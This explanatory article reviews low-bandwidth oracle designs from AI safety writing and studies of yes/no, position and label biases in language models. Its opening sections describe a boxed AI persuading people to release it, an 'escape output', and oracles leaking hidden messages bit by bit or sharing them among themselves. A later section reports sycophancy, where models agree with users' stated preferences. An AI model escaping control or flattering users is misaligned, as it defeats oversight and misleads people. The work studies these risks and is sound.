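# Acquiescence and option-order biases in yes/no and multiple-choice answers from language models

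## What is a low-bandwidth oracle, and what is limiting its answers meant to achieve?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that may act only by answering questions. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". The restriction is meant to let people get some use out of an AI that is too capable to trust with more freedom. The proposal predates the AI systems now in use, most of which are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People often ask these models yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and the answers often depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as whether the question invites a "yes", which option comes first, or which letter labels it. Survey researchers have known of similar habits in human respondents for decades. This raises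 the question of whether limiting an AI to a one-word answer also keeps the way a question is asked from affecting the answer.

### The oracle proposal

An early paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains that an AI sealed in a box with no manipulators cannot build or break anything, but it can still talk, so it might persuade someone to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested this by playing the boxed AI against people who stood to gain $10 if they kept him in. He persuaded them to release him in three of five attempts, and a superhuman system would presumably do better.

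One remedy in that paper is to limit the oracle's output. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need much longer to persuade anyone. The paper cautions that every further question gives the oracle another chance to pass on a piece of a hidden message, and that even very short answers could still steer people through their content.

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) turned the idea of limiting an oracle's answers into a specific design, which he revised with Xavier O'Rorke in 2018. The model assumes that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it gives whichever answer has the highest expected reward, and that it can affect the world only through that answer. Their paper also describes a second design, the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when a rare chance event erases its answer before anyone can read it.

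The oracle's possible outputs are o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. The o's are ordinary answers. The output e is the escape output, a message that would persuade or trick its reader into letting the oracle out, after which the oracle could secure the maximum reward for itself. If e is available, an oracle clever enough to find it will give e whatever the question. The remedy is to let the oracle do nothing except name one item from a list L of permitted answers that excludes e.

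Nobody knows what e looks like, so nobody can exclude it specifically. Armstrong argues that a message able to talk a careful person into a disastrous decision is probably long. The first version of his paper framed this as a cryptography problem. Alice questions the oracle, an eavesdropper called Eve sees everything Alice receives, and the oracle gets its maximum reward if Eve learns a secret key K, which represents the persuasive argument. If the key is six bits long, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible keys. An answer chosen from a list of 32 gives Eve at most five bits, which leaves her with at least two candidate keys on average, and in this model guessing between them is not enough.

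A choice among m answers carries at most log₂ m bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, a choice among five about 2.3, and a choice among a thousand just under ten. This limit depends only on the number of possible answers, so it holds however clever the oracle is and whatever its goals are.

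Limiting the answers works only if the oracle has no other channel. *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, a forum post that sketches a forerunner of the design, therefore rules out clarifying questions from the oracle and allows only minimal observation of it. The approach also depends on a guess about the length of K, the dangerous message, which Armstrong acknowledges Alice cannot know. K might be very short if someone built the box badly and the oracle could hack it, or enormous if the oracle had to win over a large group of sceptical outsiders, each with a veto.

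Bits also add up. Ten yes/no answers in a row can spell out any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages, so an oracle with a long view could sacrifice the quality of its early answers to build up a message piece by piece. For this reason each question must be its own episode. The oracle gives one answer, receives its reward and has no stake in anything that happens afterwards. The first tenth of an escape message is then worth nothing to it, since the payoff would come in some later episode that does not count. (Armstrong warns that several oracles could still share out such a message among themselves if they all answer before any of them has received its reward.)

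### A question made of a list and a reward

The model described so far does not specify what the question is. People would ordinarily specify it with an English sentence, whereas Armstrong's design uses the list of possible answers together with the reward.

His example is picking a stock. Let L be a list of companies, and let r(o) be the rank of company o at the end of the year, with 1 for the best performer. The oracle names a company, Alice waits until the year is over, and she then enters the reward

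R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list. Armstrong also mentions a starker alternative, R(o) = 1/r(o), for an Alice who cares mostly about finding the very best stock. With five companies the rewards come out as follows.

| Final rank of the named company | (5 − r) / 4 | 1 / r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
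| 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The choice of column can change the answer. Suppose the oracle gives a utility company a 100% chance of finishing second, a start-up a 60% chance of finishing first and a 40% chance of finishing last, and the other three companies the same odds as one another. Under the first rule, the utility company is worth 0.75 and the start-up 0.60, so the oracle names the utility company. Under the second, the utility company is worth 0.50 and the start-up 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it names the start-up. Alice might use the same words under both rules, "Which of these companies will do best?", but she would be asking a different question under each.

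Alice need not supply any words. Armstrong allows her to send the oracle a message explaining the reward but regards it as optional, because a sufficiently skilled oracle could work out how she will reward it from what it knows about her. In theory, this leaves very little wording that could bias the answer.

Not every question fits this format. In *Contest* (2019), a forum post, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for suitable questions to put to either of his two designs. His example for the low-bandwidth oracle was a choice among a million AI safety projects, an answer of about twenty bits. The oracle names a team, the funders pick another team at random, and they reward the oracle if they judge a year later that its team did better.

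One entrant proposed asking whether an earthquake of a certain size would strike a certain area within a certain period, with "yes" and "no" as the permitted answers. "No" earns nothing. "Yes" earns 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it does not, where p is a number the questioner picks beforehand. If the oracle puts the chance of an earthquake at q, the expected reward for "yes" is

q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1,

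which is positive exactly when q is greater than p. So "yes" here means "the chance is above p", and it means that purely because of the payoffs. The two permitted answers could as well be "cat" and "dog".

Another entry proposed asking the oracle whether it is theoretically possible to create a safe superintelligent AI, yes or no. The possible answers are listed, but no event would ever settle the reward, so the meaning of an answer depends entirely on the wording of the question. After reading some of the early entries, Armstrong added a rule that entrants must decide on the length of each episode and how to calculate the outcome. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, which appeared in June 2020, he split the low-bandwidth prize between Wei Dai, for using the oracle to predict crime, and the commenter William_S, for having it criticise plans.

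### Little harm, and an answer worth having

The contest judged questions on safety and usefulness. A short list of answers contributes to the two in quite different ways, and they are easy to confuse.

The limit on bits per answer supports only the hope for safety. An oracle that always answered "yes" would transmit no information, so by this measure nothing could be safer. An oracle that says "yes" nine times in ten transmits at most about 0.47 bits per answer, while one that says "yes" and "no" equally often could transmit a full bit. A bias toward one answer therefore never pushes an oracle over the limit, but it reduces the information people can get from it.

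In this design, the oracle's honesty has to come from its reward. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* acknowledges this. Its oracle tries to minimise a number that people will enter a year later, and nobody has to define truth for it. Truthful answers are rewarded because the facts determine the number. Where the reward depends on human judgement, as with the research projects, the answer that earns the most reward is the one the judges will approve of, which may not be right.

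Another complication is that people read the answer before the outcome is known, so the answer can affect the outcome. If Alice buys the stock the oracle names, her purchase may help to push the price up. Armstrong prefers questions where knowing the answer does not change the outcome, or at least where the best answer is the same whether or not people see it. The worst questions are those where an unlikely outcome becomes likely simply because the oracle names it.

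Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers is meant to reduce the harm it can do, but this protection is incomplete. Bits measure how much information an answer can carry, not how much depends on it. If an engineer asks whether a bridge is safe to reopen, a mistaken "yes" carries at most one bit but could still cause serious harm. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* notes that if the list includes an option that would lead to the oracle's release, the oracle will pick it. There is a good case for using a short list to guard against persuasion, but the restriction gives no reason to believe the answer.

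### How a language model gives a restricted answer

A language model differs from Armstrong's oracle in how it receives a question. Nobody attaches a payoff to each question. Training has already fixed how the model responds, and the model receives each question as a sentence, often followed by a list of options, so the question depends on wording that Armstrong's design could do without.

There are several ways to get a restricted answer from such a system, called readouts, and they may not agree. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The most direct readout uses these probabilities. Suppose that after "Is this clause valid?" a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" 0.30, with the other 0.25 spread over thousands of other tokens. An experimenter can ignore the other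 tokens and record 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60 in favour of "yes". A second readout is to tell the model to reply in one word and record the word it writes. A third is to let the model write out some reasoning first and then take the answer from the end.

Telling a model to answer briefly also restricts it less than making long answers impossible. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts and instructed them to reply with one word. On yes/no questions, 99.4% of the replies were a bare "yes" or "no". On questions with two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void", 92.4% of the replies were just one of the options, and another 7.5% began with an option and then added more text, mostly an explanation. This extra text is a minor nuisance in a study of bias, but it would be a breach in a low-bandwidth oracle, because the list of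 allowed answers is meant to exclude that kind of free text.

The other readouts can also let through more information than the limit allows. If a person reads the model's written reasoning, the model can tell them far more than its choice. A probability reported to three decimal places is one of 1,001 possible values, which is about ten bits, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns about a very similar problem. To keep the limit, software outside the model has to discard everything except the choice.

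### Four ways an answer can lean

An option in a list has content (what it says), a label (such as A or B) and a position in the list. In a yes/no question, the labels are the words "yes" and "no". Ideally, only the content would affect which option the model chooses.

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. A respondent who answers "yes" to both "Is this clause valid?" and "Is this clause void?" may be showing it. But the same answers could come from word bias, which is a pull toward the word "yes" or the word "no", regardless of which one means agreement. A change of wording can expose word bias. Braun asked models both "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A respondent with a pull toward "no" answers "no" to both, and so rejects the clause the first time and accepts it the second.

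Position bias is a tendency to favor an option because of where it appears in the list. For example, a respondent with a strong bias toward the first option, when asked whether a trout, a bat or a robin is a mammal, chooses the trout if it is listed first and the robin if that is listed first. Label bias is a tendency to favor an option because of the symbol attached to it, so whichever animal is labeled A has an advantage, even if A is printed at the bottom. Most multiple-choice tests always put A at the top, so a preference for that option could come from either bias or both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to separate the letters from their usual positions.

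### What surveys found in people

Krosnick's 1999 review of survey research gathered the evidence for these habits in human respondents. Across ten studies of acquiescence, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. In another eight, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when the question set it against an alternative. Krosnick estimated the average effect at about 10% and found comparable acquiescence in true/false and yes/no questions. The habit also affects factual questions, as people answer yes/no questions correctly more often when the correct answer is "yes".

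The order of options affects people's answers too. In the studies Krosnick reviewed, every order effect favoured options near the top when respondents read the list themselves, and nearly all favoured the last options when an interviewer read it aloud. Renumbering a 0-to-10 rating scale to run from −5 to +5 can also shift answers, apparently because some respondents take the numbers as a clue to what the points mean. This is a rough human parallel to label bias, though it works through the meaning of the labels, whereas a pull toward the letter A would not.

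Krosnick's preferred explanation for much of this was satisficing, which is settling for an acceptable answer to save the effort of finding the best one. Someone reading down a list stops at the first option that seems reasonable. Someone given an assertion looks for reasons to agree and tires before looking for reasons to disagree. This account fits the finding that acquiescence is more common on difficult questions, among tired respondents and among people with more limited cognitive skills. It fits less well with the finding that people who care little about a topic are no more prone to acquiescence than people who care a lot.

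Braun started from the reasonable guess that language models might have learned the human habit of agreeing from text that people wrote, even though models do not get tired halfway through a questionnaire.

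## Do language models lean toward "yes" or toward "no"?

Early evidence gave this guess only partial support. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 176 two-option opinion questions from surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center and rewrote each one to suggest its first option. For example, one original asked whether the United States had become more united or more divided since the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offered "Yes" and "No" as answers. They asked nine models (seven variants of Llama 2 and two of GPT-3.5, all now several generations old) each version 50 times and measured how much more often each model chose the suggested view in the rewritten version.

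Six of the nine models moved significantly toward the suggestion, by between 1.9 and 18.5 percentage points. One mid-sized Llama 2 model moved 11.9 points away from it, and the other two barely moved. The models also reacted to changes that people tend to ignore. Suggestive wording raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices of the first option by 5.5 points, but scrambling the letters inside words lowered them by as much as 28.7 points. The smaller shift is hard to interpret as a human-like habit of agreeing when scrambled letters have a larger effect than the suggestion.

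Braun saw no consistent pattern in these results and suspected that the rewriting had added noise. "Wouldn't you agree…?" is a negative yes/no question, and it isn't always clear whether a "yes" means agreement. People also answer differently when a question contains a negative.

### Five ways to ask about a clause

Braun's own study used plainer wording and far more questions, with 7,595 items from nine tasks (seven in English, one in German and one in Polish). All the texts were legal documents, though some tasks were more about language than law, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o.

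Each model received every item in five phrasings. The neutral phrasing asked what kind of clause this was and offered two answers, such as "Valid" and "Void". The other four were yes/no questions: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?" If the models tended to agree, they should have said "yes" to "Is this clause valid?" more often than they chose "Valid" under the neutral phrasing.

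In English, by contrast, all five models shifted toward "no" when asked a plain yes/no question. GPT-4o chose the first option in 2,129 of 3,394 neutral replies (62.7%) but said "yes" to the yes/no question in only 1,249 (36.8%). Its second-option answers, counting "no" as the second option, therefore rose 70%, from 1,265 to 2,145. The increase was 31% for Llama-3.3-70B, 144% for Gemma, 190% for Llama-3.1-8B and 203% for Mistral. "Do you agree…?" had a similar effect in all five models, and "Don't you agree…?" had a weaker one.

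Braun then looked at "Do you disagree…?", where "no" means accepting the first option. In four of the five models, "no" answers still outnumbered the second-option answers given under the neutral phrasing. In the fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, there were 83% fewer. He concluded that, in English, the models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

This last comparison is weaker than it looks. If "no" accepts the first option, the natural baseline for "no" answers is how often the model chose that option under the neutral phrasing. All five models answered "no" less often than that. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the first option 2,129 times under the neutral phrasing and answered "no" 1,476 times.

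The "agree" and "disagree" questions can also show a lean without the neutral phrasing. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions about each clause, so half of its answers should be "no", whatever the facts about the clauses. The table below gives the share of "no" answers, calculated from Braun's English counts. The first option was the correct answer for 49.5% of the English items, so the first two columns should be close to that figure.

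| Model | First option, neutral phrasing | "Yes" to the plain yes/no question | "No" across "agree" and "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9% | 59.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 79.7% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 87.9% | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 37.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 36.8% | 50.9% |

The direction of the lean depends on the comparison. Relative to the neutral phrasing, all five models lean toward "no". Relative to the correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma answer "yes" too often and the other three too rarely. Across the two opposite questions, GPT-4o is almost balanced and the other four answer "yes" more than they should. Some of this last result could come from models misreading "disagree". Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to 92% of the "disagree" questions, which is hard to explain by the content of the clauses.

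Braun's results for the other two languages did not form a clear pattern either. Switching from the neutral phrasing to the yes/no question changed the number of second-option answers by −24% to +220% in German and by −29% to +536% in Polish. He tried only one prompt for each phrasing, which is a limitation because small differences in wording may decide the answer. In *FramingQA* (2026), a later benchmark covering law, medicine and finance, models that answered a question correctly could fail when the same framing was worded differently. Braun's prompts also always printed "Yes" before "No". Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that "no" in such a question is at once a verdict, a word and the last option.

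### Telling a lean from a lack of knowledge

A model that says "no" too often may have a lean, or it may simply be bad at the task. Two rates help to tell these apart. The hit rate, H, is the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" to which the model says "yes". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of questions with the correct answer "no" to which the model also says "yes". If p is the proportion of questions whose correct answer is "yes", then

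share of "yes" answers = pH + (1 − p)F

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

A model that knows nothing about the subject has equal hit and false-alarm rates. Both are 0.5 if it answers by coin toss and 1 if it always says "yes". Knowledge raises the hit rate above the false-alarm rate, while a lean toward "yes" raises both rates and a lean toward "no" lowers both.

Suppose one model has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.45, and another has rates of 0.55 and 0.05. The gap between the two rates is 0.50 for both models, but the first leans toward "yes" and the second toward "no". On a dataset where half of the correct answers are "yes", each model scores 75%. If 80% of the correct answers are "yes", the first model scores 87% and the second scores 63%. If only 20% are "yes", the scores swap, even though the models are the same.

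Something similar happened on Braun's German task, which asked whether a clause in a consumer contract was void. Only 37 of the 755 clauses were, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 95%. Changing from the neutral phrasing to the yes/no question raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43% to 92% by lowering its false-alarm rate from 58% to 4%. But its hit rate also fell, from 70% to 11%, so it identified only four of the 37 void clauses.

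On another task, a shift in the same direction lowered accuracy. This English task asked whether a clause capped liability, meaning that it limited what one party can claim from the other, and exactly half of the clauses did. Under the neutral phrasing, Llama-3.3-70B had a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 34%. Under the yes/no question, these fell to 32% and 1%. The model now rarely reported caps that weren't there, but it missed most of the real ones, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 66%.

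When GPT-4o shifted toward "no" in English, it also became better at telling the clauses apart. Its hit rate fell from 81% to 68%, but its false-alarm rate fell from 45% to 6%, so the gap between them grew from 36 to 62 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, and 661 of the 880 additional answers equivalent to the second option were correct. A bias toward "no" alone would have lowered both rates without improving the model's ability to tell the clauses apart so much.

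Most of this shift also came from the task about caps on liability. On that task, GPT-4o's answers in favour of a cap fell from 1,226 to 214. This drop of 1,012 is larger than the net drop of 880 across all seven English tasks, because on the other six combined, GPT-4o answered "yes" slightly more often than it had chosen the first option under the neutral phrasing. For each of the other four models, the cap task accounts for at least 72% of the overall drop.

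One likely reason is that the two versions of the question were not quite equivalent. In the neutral version, the models chose "Cap" or "Uncapped" to describe what the clause specified about liability. A clause about something else fits neither option, since "Uncapped" suggests that the clause makes liability unlimited. "No" is a much easier answer to give, because it only denies that the clause sets a cap. A task about poaching another company's customers had a similar problem. When the options were "Restricted" and "Unrestricted", all five models answered "Restricted" every time, although half of the clauses contained no such restriction. When the options were "yes" and "no", they were right 94% to 98% of the time.

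Braun's result is good evidence that changing the format of a question changes the answer, but much weaker evidence of a general bias toward "no", because answers to the neutral phrasing were sometimes strongly skewed too.

### Balanced questions about the world

Researchers can avoid relying on a neutral phrasing by using a dataset in which "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) built two such datasets, each with about 2,100 questions, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. The questions in one are about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. Those in the other follow a sentence of context, as in "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?"

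They defined bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. It ranges from −1 for a model that always says "no" to +1 for one that always says "yes". Let H be the rate of "yes" answers when "yes" is correct, and F the rate when "no" is correct. If the correct answers are evenly split, bias equals H + F − 1 and accuracy equals (1 + H − F) / 2. Bias then depends on the sum of the two rates and accuracy on their difference, which separates a model's lean from its knowledge.

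Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open-weight models, four each from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. They took the answers from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" rather than from written replies, so the models could not refuse.

Many of the models had a clear lean, but its direction varied with the questions and the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned toward "yes" on the general-knowledge questions. On the questions with a sentence of context, MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "no". When Bhatt and Ivanova added an instruction and two worked examples, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", MPT's slight lean toward "yes" on the general-knowledge questions became a lean toward "no", and the other three families leaned less.

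Models within a family tended to lean the same way under the same conditions. Each family included both base models, which have learned only to continue text, and versions trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions were less biased on average for both datasets and both kinds of prompt, by 0.04 to 0.17 on the scale from −1 to +1. Measuring a model's average preference on a dataset and subtracting it brought the lean close to zero and usually raised accuracy slightly, so some errors had come from the lean rather than from a lack of knowledge.

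If people said "yes" so readily simply because the word is common, models trained on huge amounts of text should do the same. The models don't do so consistently, so Bhatt and Ivanova suggest that the human habit is mainly social, a product of wanting to conform or make a good impression. This seems plausible, although their 16 models are fairly small and a yes/no question about iguanas puts little social pressure on the person answering.

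Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a more consistent bias toward the negative. They had several models simulate people judging statements about values and the sentiment of texts, and compared answers given as a two-way choice with answers on a continuous scale. Because this study also compares formats, it doesn't show which one comes closer to what the model would otherwise say.

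### Agreeing with a question and agreeing with a person

When people ask a model to confirm a choice they have made, its answer can lean toward what they seem to want to hear. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It resembles acquiescence but depends on the user revealing a preference, while acquiescence requires only an assertion to agree with.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured this in 106 models, using 20 decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. Every prompt asked for only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" about both options, so a model that always prefers one of them says "yes" half the time. He then turned the question into a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?". The average shares of "yes" were as follows.

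| Wording | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On the first neutral question, the average model shows almost no lean. It looks inclined to answer "no" when Willow is mentioned beforehand, and "yes" when the question is "Should I go with Luna?" Parikh's explanation is that a model can approve of both names as good enough but may avoid ranking them once both are mentioned. Individual models vary far more than the averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "yes" to 24% of the questions in the first wording, 2% in the second and 59% in the third. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "yes" to 91% in the first and 56% in the second.

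A "no" in this experiment may also be a refusal or mean "it depends". A reader who checked a sample of the longer replies judged that this was true of 24 of the 47 that began with "no". Parikh therefore draws conclusions only from how often models say "yes". The same problem could affect any study that allows only two answers to a question of taste.

The effect of the endings is surprising if models simply give the answer the user wants. Adding "right?", as in "Luna is the better choice, right?", makes that answer clear, yet it lowered agreement on average in every wording. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model. Part of that difference may come from meaning, because "maybe" can turn the sentence into a claim that Luna might be better, which a model could accept for both names. The difference is smaller, though still about 21 points, for "I should go with Luna, maybe?",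 where that reading is less natural.

In the first wording, "right?" also affected older and newer models differently. Its effect went from a 4-point rise in GPT-3.5-Turbo to a 28-point fall in GPT-6.1-Sol, and from a 7-point rise in Claude 3 Haiku to a 39-point fall in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh cannot tell whether greater capability or some change in training caused this. The trend disappears with "Should I go with Luna?" because old and new models alike resist.

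Some leading questions still make the newer models more likely to agree. When the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most strongly. The models seem to resist a particular kind of sentence rather than the pressure to agree.

Parikh tested how much of this came from the word "yes" by replacing "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varying which letter meant which. The resistance to "right?" persisted in 48 of the 49 models where it had been clear, but much of the agreement with "right?" disappeared. In MythoMax, an older open model, the rise shrank from 32 points to 4, and in Qwen-2.5-72B it shrank from 16 to zero. The agreement in those models apparently came more from a bias toward the word "yes" than from deference to the user.

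Parikh also tested checkpoints from four open projects, which publish their models at successive stages of training. Two of the four base models agreed more when the user stated a preference, by 17 and 19 points, and the other two showed little or no effect. After the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, the increase was between 18 and 36 points in all four. None of the base models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but all of the finished models did. Models may learn some of this agreement from human writing, but the later training clearly adds to it.

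### Is "acquiescence" the right name?

On ordinary yes/no questions, language models mostly do not show the general tendency to agree that Krosnick found in people. Bhatt and Ivanova found leans toward both "yes" and "no" within the same family of models, and the direction of the lean in Braun's data depends on what the answers are compared with.

The best evidence for calling this bias "acquiescence" comes from Braun's "agree" and "disagree" questions, where four of the five models said "yes" more than half of the time. But an attraction to the word "yes" would produce the same result without any agreement, and Parikh's letters show that this attraction is strong in at least some models. The term also suggests a cause. Krosnick attributed acquiescence in people to saving effort, but these experiments don't show that anything similar causes a model's "yes".

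Models agree more when a user states a preference. This is the most consistent result, but "sycophancy" describes it better. For everything else, "yes/no lean" is a safer term, as long as the writer specifies the model, wording and dataset. Someone who measures a lean toward "yes" on general-knowledge questions and subtracts it from the same model's answers about a contract could easily correct them in the wrong direction.

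## Which part of a yes/no question moves the answer?

A model's lean toward "no" could come from the verdict that "no" expresses, the word itself, or its position as the last option, and each cause would need a different correction. The most detailed attempt to separate these causes uses moral questions and builds on an earlier study of moral dilemmas.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models favoured doing nothing over acting even more strongly than people do. However, a model that answers "no" to "Should she act?" may be favouring either inaction or the word "no". In a second experiment, with 490 participants, they therefore reworded the question so that "yes" recommended what "no" had recommended before. One could ask, for example, whether a doctor should give a patient a drug and then whether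 the doctor should withhold it. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to both versions of a question, so the wording affected which action they recommended. People showed no such tendency.

Cheung told 404 Media that this surprised her team. Their paper suggests that the bias may come from the later training that makes a model behave like a good chatbot. The evidence is mixed, since instruction-trained versions showed less bias on average in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests.

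Asking the reversed question, called a polarity flip, shows that something other than the content affects the answer, but not what. If a model answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", any of the three pulls could be the cause.

### Reversing the question and the order

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these features separately across 20 moral dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from the earlier study's materials. The dilemmas cover topics such as harming some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each offers a choice between an option that does best on a simple count of good and bad consequences and one that follows a moral rule.

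Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Several models ran at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million separate requests. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

The basic unit is a flip pair, which is two versions of a question that differ in one respect. Let X be the cost-benefit course in a dilemma. To test for a pull toward "yes" or "no", Huang asked "Do you approve X?" and "Do you oppose X?", changing only the verb. Let p₊ be the probability that the model sides with X when this takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability that it sides with X when this takes a "no". Then

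z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋.

The quantity z estimates the model's stance on X, and b measures its bias toward answering "yes" or "no". A model that sides with X equally often under both questions has b = 0, whatever its stance. A model that always says "yes" has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so z = 0 and b = 1. A model that always says "no" has b = −1.

At this point b still mixes the word with its position. Huang therefore asked each question twice, once telling the model to answer "yes or no" and once "no or yes". A model that favours the last option leans toward "no" under the first instruction and toward "yes" under the second, while a model that favours the word "no" leans the same way under both. If b₁ is the pull with "yes" first and b₂ the pull with "no" first, then

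position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2.

A negative position term means the model is biased toward the last option, and a negative word term means it is biased toward "no". Here is an invented example.

| Order of the options | p₊ | p₋ | Stance z | Pull b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" first | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| "no" first | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The position term is (−0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = −0.15 and the word term is (−0.40 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.25. Their sum is the −0.40 in the first row, and the word term minus the position term is the −0.10 in the second. More than a third of the −0.40 comes from position, but someone who had used only the usual order might have attributed all of it to the word "no". The model favours X in both rows, but with "yes" first it sides with X only half the time when that means answering "yes".

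### Replacing the words with letters

The word term is ambiguous because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang had the models answer "A" or "B" instead of "yes" or "no", and reversed the question, the meanings of the letters and their order to produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each question. Across the eight versions, each letter and each position stands for "yes" half the time, so any preference for a letter or position cancels out. Reversing the question cancels the model's stance in the same way. If affirmative answers still outnumber negative ones, the model has what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative verdict rather than for a particular word, letter or position.

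Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest pull in the study, −0.91, with reasoning switched off and "yes" first. It answered "yes" to only about 5% of the questions, whereas a consistent respondent would answer "yes" to half. The word term was −0.70 and the position term was −0.21. When letters replaced the words, verdict attachment was +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a pull of only −0.08 with "yes" first and a word term of −0.03, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. The percentages below, calculated from Huang's figures, are the shares of affirmative answers, averaged over dilemmas and orders. A consistent respondent's two percentages would add up to 100%.

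| Model and answer format | Affirms "approve" | Affirms "oppose" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, "yes" and "no" | 8% | 22% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5, letters | 53% | 51% | 104% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, "yes" and "no" | 41% | 56% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, letters | 57% | 85% | 142% |

Sonnet 4.5 rejects both questions when it has to answer with the words "yes" and "no" and is nearly balanced when it answers with letters. Luna does the reverse. Huang concludes that a check that only reverses the question and the order of "yes" and "no" would rank Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model in the study and Luna as one of the best, and would miss Luna's largest bias.

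Sonnet 4.5 was still biased with letter labels, which removed the pull of one symbol but introduced a pull toward another. It had a pull of 0.40 toward the letter B, whatever B stood for. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.32 toward B.

The evidence that Sonnet 4.5 favors negative words is fairly good. Huang also tested other pairs of labels, including the Chinese words for yes and no, and swapped their meanings in half of the questions. Sonnet 4.5 leaned by 0.71 toward the Chinese word for "no", and by 0.60 toward "I do not" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not". These figures come from only eight and nine dilemmas, but they are large and agree with the result for "yes" and "no".

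### Is verdict attachment a hidden preference?

Luna's preference for the affirmative appeared with all five pairs of labels that Huang tested in full and at all three reasoning settings, with values between +0.16 and +0.42. GPT-5.4-mini also favored the affirmative with every pair when it did not reason. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent. Its verdict attachment was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with the numbers 1 and 2, but slightly negative with plus and minus signs.

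Huang argues that this preference is also present when Luna answers "yes" or "no", where swapping the order of the words cannot reveal it, but this doesn't quite follow. The word term and verdict attachment both measure the excess of affirmative answers, the first with words and the second with letters, so a preference for the affirmative should raise both. It would have no visible effect on the word term only if a similarly strong pull toward the word "no" cancelled it, and Huang's other tests don't suggest that Luna has one. With the labels "I do" and "I do not", for example, Luna leaned by 0.29 toward "I do". Luna's preference for the affirmative may arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into another symbol.

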